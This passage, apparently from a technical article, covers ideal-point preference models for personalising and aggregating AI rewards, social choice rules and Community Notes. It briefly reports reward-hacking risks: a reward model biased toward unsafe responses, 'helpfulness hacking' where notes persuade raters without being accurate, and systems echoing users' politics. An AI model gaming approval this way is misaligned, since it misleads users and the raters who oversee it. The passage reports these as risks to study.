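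For unseen users, researchers should give every method the same answers to the same questions. If one method chooses its own questions, they should also run it with random ones. They should fit each new person's weights until the weights stop changing, which takes very little computation.

The models should be tested on real people's own choices. Simulated users are useful for checking that a method can find known kinds of differences, and a method that fails this check probably has a fault. But passing it shows little about human disagreement, because the simulation already assumes how people differ. At least some of the annotators should answer some questions twice, to estimate how accurate a perfect model would be. If people give their more usual answer only 73% of the time, a model that predicts 70% of answers correctly can improve by only three percentage points.

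Finally, every method needs to be compared with a version of itself that has one prototype or one shared function, because only a gain over that version shows that differences between people matter. PAL-B-Large made such a gain on the relabelled summaries, where K = 2 scored 33 points higher than K = 1. PAL's win over another reward model on Pick-a-Pic is not evidence of this kind, because PAL used K = 1 there.

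### Checks to run on one's own data

Anyone who fits such a model can compare it with the K = 1 version on their own data. The two versions should have the same network, training comparisons and tuning, so that only the number of prototypes differs. It is best to compute the difference in accuracy for each person and then average over people, because comparisons from the same person are not independent evidence about the population. If extra prototypes improve accuracy by an average of 2 percentage points over 20 people, with a standard deviation of 8 points between people, the standard error is 1.8 points and the gain could easily be due to chance.

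A test on new comparisons by users who are in the training data should leave out whole prompts or conversations, because a model can score well by remembering the topic if comparisons from one conversation appear in both the training and test data. Evaluators should also check the accuracy for each person or group. For example, a rule that always picks the longer summary scores 71% on the 31 relabelled annotators, but it is always right for 22 of them and always wrong for the other nine.

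Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the predictions are, so it helps to check whether choices given a probability of 0.8 occur about 80% of the time. This matters particularly for PAL-B, whose vectors all have length one or less. The utilities of two responses can therefore differ by at most 2, and a plain logistic link cannot give a probability above 0.88. Multiplying the utility differences by a constant chosen on held-out comparisons can correct this.

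For people left out of training, it helps to plot accuracy on their held-out comparisons after fitting their weights to 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 of their answers. With no answers, everyone gets the average weights, so accuracy should be close to that of the model with K = 1. If it is much worse, the shared parts have probably overfitted to the people in the training data. If accuracy stays flat as answers are added, either the new people hardly differ in ways the prototypes can express, or the fitting of their weights has failed.

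Refitting the weights from several starting points can detect a failed fit. Another test is to predict each new person's choices from somebody else's answers. If the predictions are just as accurate as before, the model has learned nothing about the individual, and the K = 1 model would work equally well.

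## Using the fitted model to train or steer an AI system

A fitted ideal point model gives a reward function for each person, equal to minus the squared distance between a response and that person's ideal point. A developer can use these reward functions to give people different responses, or combine them to train one system for everyone.

### Serving one person

The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the language model unchanged and chooses among its responses:

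1. Estimate the person's ideal point from a few of their comparisons.
2. Generate n responses to their prompt with an ordinary language model.
3. Compute each response's position and its squared distance from the ideal point.
4. Show the person the closest response.

Generating several responses and choosing the one closest to a person's ideal works only if the language model sometimes writes suitable responses. Suppose the level of detail in its responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the person's ideal is 2. The chance that at least one response comes within 0.25 of the ideal is 36% with 16 responses and 94% with 100. Someone whose tastes are unusual in several respects at once would need many more.

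The alternative is to train the language model on the person's reward, using the same reinforcement learning as with a shared one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π, π₀).

Here π is the trained model's policy, the probability it gives to each response, and π₀ is the original model's policy. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets how much the reward counts. If the model can represent any policy, the best policy gives each response x a probability proportional to π₀(x) exp(βu(x)), where u is the person's utility.

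In the example, training moves the average level of detail from 0 to 4β/(1 + 2β), which is 1.33 for β = 1 and 1.82 for β = 5, and never exceeds the ideal of 2. If the reward were only the linear part of the same utility, as in a vector model, the average would be 4 for β = 1 and 20 for β = 5. An ideal point therefore limits how far training moves the average, but the limit will be wrong if the ideal point is badly estimated.

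Training a separate language model for each person is usually too expensive. One alternative is to train a single model that takes the person's position as an input, as personalised DPO does with its user vectors. Another is to steer the model while it generates text. Shenfeld and colleagues did this in their PRISM experiments with value augmented sampling, which estimates the reward each possible continuation will lead to and favours those with higher estimates. Because PReF's rewards are weighted sums of shared functions, the estimates for those functions can be reused for a new person once that person's weights are known. The same should be true of PAL-B, and of PAL-A with a linear f.

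The evidence that any of this improves generated text comes mainly from PReF. Volunteers preferred its responses to GPT-4o's 67% of the time. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with telling the language model what the person wants, using instructions that PRISM's participants had written for how a model should behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for PReF after five answers from the person and 80.2% after ten. However, a language model judged this comparison, and PReF is a vector model that was used here without training a policy.

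PAL's developers tested only how well it predicts preferences. Shenfeld and colleagues report poor results for PAL, but these may also measure prediction. A model that predicts well may still be a poor guide for choosing responses, because picking the highest-scoring of many responses also favours those it scores too high. A direct test would ask people to compare responses chosen for their own ideal point, for a stranger's and for the average, without telling them which is which.

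### Combining people's rewards

Sometimes one system has to serve everybody, for example when it answers new users or writes text that the public will read. The developer then has to combine the rewards, and the obvious way is to average them. As in the earlier example with A and B, the average ranks responses as one person at the mean ideal point would. If ā is that mean and aᵢ are the individual points, then for any response x

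average of |x − aᵢ|² = |x − ā|² + average of |aᵢ − ā|².

Training on the average reward gives the same policy as training for a single person at the mean ideal point ā. To see this, write x − aᵢ as (x − ā) − (aᵢ − ā), expand the square and average over people. The cross terms average to zero because the deviations aᵢ − ā do. The squared deviations average to the variance of the ideal points, which does not depend on the response x. The same result holds for a shared Mahalanobis distance. In PAL-A, one has to average the points after applying f. In PAL-B, the average reward is that of a person with the average weights.

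Another rule is to maximise the utility of whoever is worst off. The best response is then the centre of the smallest ball that contains everyone's ideal point. A third rule is to choose the response that a majority prefers to every other, if there is one. The table shows the best response under each of the three rules for the earlier population, with 60% of people at −1 and 40% at 1.

| Rule | Response chosen | Utility at −1 | Utility at 1 | Average utility |
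|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | −0.2 | −0.64 | −1.44 | −0.96 |
| Best for the worst-off | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 |
| Majority | −1 | 0 | −4 | −1.60 |

Protecting the worst-off involves little sacrifice here, but the rule ignores how many people hold each position. It would still choose 0 if 99 of 100 people were at −1 and the other was at 1. The rule is also sensitive to errors. If the model wrongly placed that last person at 9, the rule's choice would move from 0 to 4, while the mean would move by only 0.08.

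Some rules compromise between the first two. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise average utility while keeping everyone's utility above a lower limit. They assume linear utilities, but the same approach works with ideal points. The limit keeps the response within a set distance of each person's ideal point, and the best permitted response is the one closest to the mean. With a limit of −1.21, the choice in the example moves from −0.2 to −0.1. The strictest limit that any response can meet is −1, which gives the worst-off rule. Ge and colleagues instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of people's utilities from the average. With a multiple of 0.1, the choice is again about −0.1, and from about 0.2 upwards it is 0.

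Fitting a separate ideal point for each person can be worthwhile even if the developer will build only one system. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward fitted to pooled comparisons can rank response y above response x even when every annotator prefers x. This can happen because the same few parameters must fit all the comparisons, so the best overall fit may get a unanimous one wrong. Averaging the ideal points avoids this, because if everyone's point is closer to x than to y, the mean is too. Pooled Bradley-Terry scores can also change when near-copies of a response are added to the dataset, while the mean of known ideal points does not depend on which responses are available.

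Using the mean gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose there are ten people, six at −1 and four at 1. If one of the four answers every question as if they were at 3, the mean moves from −0.2 to 0, closer to that person's true position. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences, removes this incentive. But with squared distance, its expected loss is twice the variance, so the average utility in the example falls from −0.96 with the mean to −1.92 with a random dictatorship.

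### Majorities in more than one dimension

When ideal points lie on a line, the majority rule chooses the median one. In two or more dimensions, usually no response beats every other. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, roughly speaking, if the number of people is odd, a response can do so only if one person's ideal point is exactly at that response and the others' pair off in opposite directions from it.

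The difficulty arises with just three people, if they are not all on one line. Any response lies off the line through at least one pair of them, and moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both people in the pair. So for any response, there is another that two of the three people prefer. Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that in such cases a series of majority votes can generally lead from any response to any other. In the next table, the three people are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and each response beats the one above it by two votes to one.

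| Response | Squared distance from (0, 0) | from (4, 0) | from (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| (2.9, 2.9) | 16.8 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| (2.9, −2.8) | 16.3 | 9.1 | 54.7 |
| (6.7, 1) | 45.9 | 8.3 | 53.9 |
| (−6.6, 1) | 44.6 | 113.4 | 52.6 |

After four votes, all three people are much worse off than at the start. The example shows that "what the majority prefers" may not be a definite target. Developers do not train language models by a series of votes like this, and the problem is milder in a large population spread evenly around a centre, because central responses lose only narrowly.

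Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, handles cycles by allowing the policy to choose at random. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other policy. For the earlier items D, E and F, where the majorities formed a cycle, that policy would choose each item a third of the time. When one response beats all the others, the policy always chooses it. For the people at −1 and 1, that response is the majority's ideal, which leaves the other 40% with a utility of −4.

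### Whether people's utilities are comparable

Averaging utilities assumes they are comparable between people, but each person's utilities are measured in units of their own noise. Suppose the people at 1 care three times as much about each unit of squared distance as the people at −1, and are also three times as noisy. Their choices would look the same as before, but the response with the highest average utility would be at the weighted mean, (0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3 × 1)/(0.6 + 0.4 × 3), which is 0.33 instead of −0.2.

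The worst-off rule requires an even stronger assumption, that everyone is equally satisfied at their own ideal point, where the model sets their utility to 0. Comparisons cannot test this, which is why Shirali and colleagues' argument for weighted sums excludes the worst-off rule.

Wojtowicz and colleagues defend weighted sums with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences obey the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem does not determine the weights. Ge and colleagues set them by assumption, giving everyone a preference vector of the same length. One can defend equal weights as a principle, like one person, one vote, without claiming to have measured how much anyone cares. This seems the best reply available,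 but it means the developer has chosen the weights and should say so.

Another approach is to bound how badly a method can do in the worst case. Halpern and colleagues report such bounds, assuming that everyone's utilities lie on a scale from 0 to 1 and that the log-odds of a choice are η times the difference in utility. With one comparison per annotator and a large η, no method can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best possible average utility. Nash learning achieves this guarantee. A pooled Bradley-Terry reward can do worse, with a guarantee somewhere between the order of 1/η² and 1/η.

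### When the middle suits nobody

The compromise of −0.2 is nobody's ideal in the example, but it wins because squared distance makes one large deviation worse than several small ones. If disutility were ordinary distance, the average would be 0.96 at −0.2 and 0.80 at −1, so the majority's ideal would win. In the budget experiments of Amster and colleagues, most answers favoured spreading deviations out, which fits squared distance. Squared distance may also fit preferences about an answer's length. But on a moral question that divides people, both sides may dislike a vague answer more than the model predicts.

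Offering several responses avoids the compromise. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026), a model generates k responses and the user picks one. The win rate is how often a random user likes their favourite of the k at least as much as a single response from a competing model. The highest win rate that any method can guarantee against every competitor is k/(k + 1), which is two thirds with two responses and 80% with four. Drawing the k responses independently from one suitably trained policy achieves this rate.

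Nash learning does not provide the same guarantee, because extra draws don't help if the policy always gives the majority's favourite response. In the example, all ten draws would produce the response at −1. A policy that chose between −1 and 1 with equal probability would have an 87.5% chance of showing a given person their ideal response at least once in three draws.

Ge and colleagues also study how to choose a set of responses, scoring each set by the average utility people get from their favourite response in it. If utility is based on squared distance and responses can go anywhere in the space, finding the best set becomes k-means clustering, a standard method that places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Two responses at −1 and 1 would give everyone in the example a utility of 0.

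Reading several responses takes time, and Cai and Zheng suggest that a small model could predict which one the user would pick. The system would then do best-of-n sampling with a personal reward. None of this helps when everyone has to see the same text.

### What personal rewards can reinforce and reveal

A reward fitted to what someone likes will also favour responses that they like but should not get. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) offers some evidence, although its reward is shared by all users. It describes a reward model that predicts whether users of the Meta AI chatbot will give a response a "Love" reaction. The model was biased towards unsafe responses, and filtering such examples out of its training data barely reduced the bias. The researchers trained the language model on this reward together with two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety. A personal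 reward would need a similar safeguard. With best-of-n sampling, the developer can discard unsafe responses before ranking the rest.

A safety filter would not stop a system from telling people what they already believe. If someone prefers answers that share their politics, a system that maximises their fitted reward will favour those answers. An ideal point model does not reward ever more extreme answers, whereas a vector model can. A developer could also personalise only some attributes. For someone at (2, 1) on detail and politics, in a population whose mean is (0, 0), the system could aim for (2, 0), which keeps their preferred level of detail but uses the population mean for politics. This requires a latent space that separates detail from politics, and a learned space may not.

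The fitted positions can also expose beliefs that people have not stated. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, estimates a number for each participant from how they rate other people's notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that in practice this number closely tracks political ideology, with negative values for left-leaning rating patterns and positive values for right-leaning ones.

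A developer could keep each person's weights on their own device, since scoring responses requires only those weights and the shared parts of the model. Showing people their estimated position and letting them change or delete it would also help. But where tastes are related to beliefs, a more accurate model of someone's tastes will usually reveal more about their beliefs, so some of the risk is unavoidable.

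### Community Notes and training on its signal

Community Notes is the most prominent system in use that resembles an ideal point model. Participants write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of the model, which predicts the rating of note n by user u as

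μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

The first term is the overall average tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this user is. The product of the two factors, fᵤ and fₙ, measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The note's intercept, iₙ, is its helpfulness score. Fitting attributes as much of the ratings as possible to the factors, so a note gets a high intercept only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful.

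The factors make Community Notes a vector model. The further right a rater is, the more the model predicts they will like a right-leaning note, with no peak. The intercept also sets it apart from an ideal point model, where an item's position x completely determines the part of its utility that everyone shares, −|x|², so each rater would like two notes at the same position equally. In Community Notes, one of the two can have a higher intercept, for instance because it cites better sources.

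Choosing notes by intercept also differs from choosing them by average rating, because the intercept is in effect the opinion of a rater with a factor of 0, whichever way the actual raters lean. Suppose 60% of raters have a factor of −1 and 40% have a factor of 1. One note has an intercept of 0.30 and a factor of 0, so it adds 0.30 to everyone's predicted rating. Another has an intercept of 0.25 and a factor of −0.4, so it adds 0.65 for the first group and subtracts 0.15 for the second. The second note has the higher average, 0.33, but the first has the higher intercept.

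Li and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback, which trains language models on this signal. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a new note. The system would compute the note's expected intercept from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward. They warn that a model trained only to maximise this score could settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and suggest also rewarding novel notes. A second danger is "helpfulness hacking", where the model learns to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate.

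Language models can write notes that people of different views like. Li and Bakker ran an AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes helpful more often than the human notes. The advantage was about ten percentage points among centrists and smaller towards the extremes, especially on the right. A smaller share of the AI notes qualified to be shown widely (13% against 18%), but the AI notes generally appeared later and so received fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores. The AI note writer used a pipeline of prompts, searches and filters, so the study did not test training on the signal.

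*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the people who run the programme, describes an AI writer that produced 52% of the notes shown widely in June 2026. It drafts notes with two models, including CN Grok, a version of the company's Grok model with extra training on Community Notes data. Other models predict which drafts raters will find helpful and discard the rest, but X still uses human ratings to decide which notes to show. The writer produced its 52% share using 22% of the ratings, so it makes efficient use of raters' time.

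These figures measure approval by raters, not accuracy. The researcher Renée DiResta built an AI note writer for the 2026 US midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she reports that raters may not approve a correction even if it is accurate and neutrally worded. Training a model on their approval would not reward it for writing accurate notes that raters don't approve.

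CN Grok shows that a company has trained a deployed language model on judgements from people with different viewpoints, but the model behind those judgements is not an ideal point model. No AI developer is known to have trained a deployed model with ideal points. Developers publish few details of their reward models, so one could have done so without outsiders knowing.
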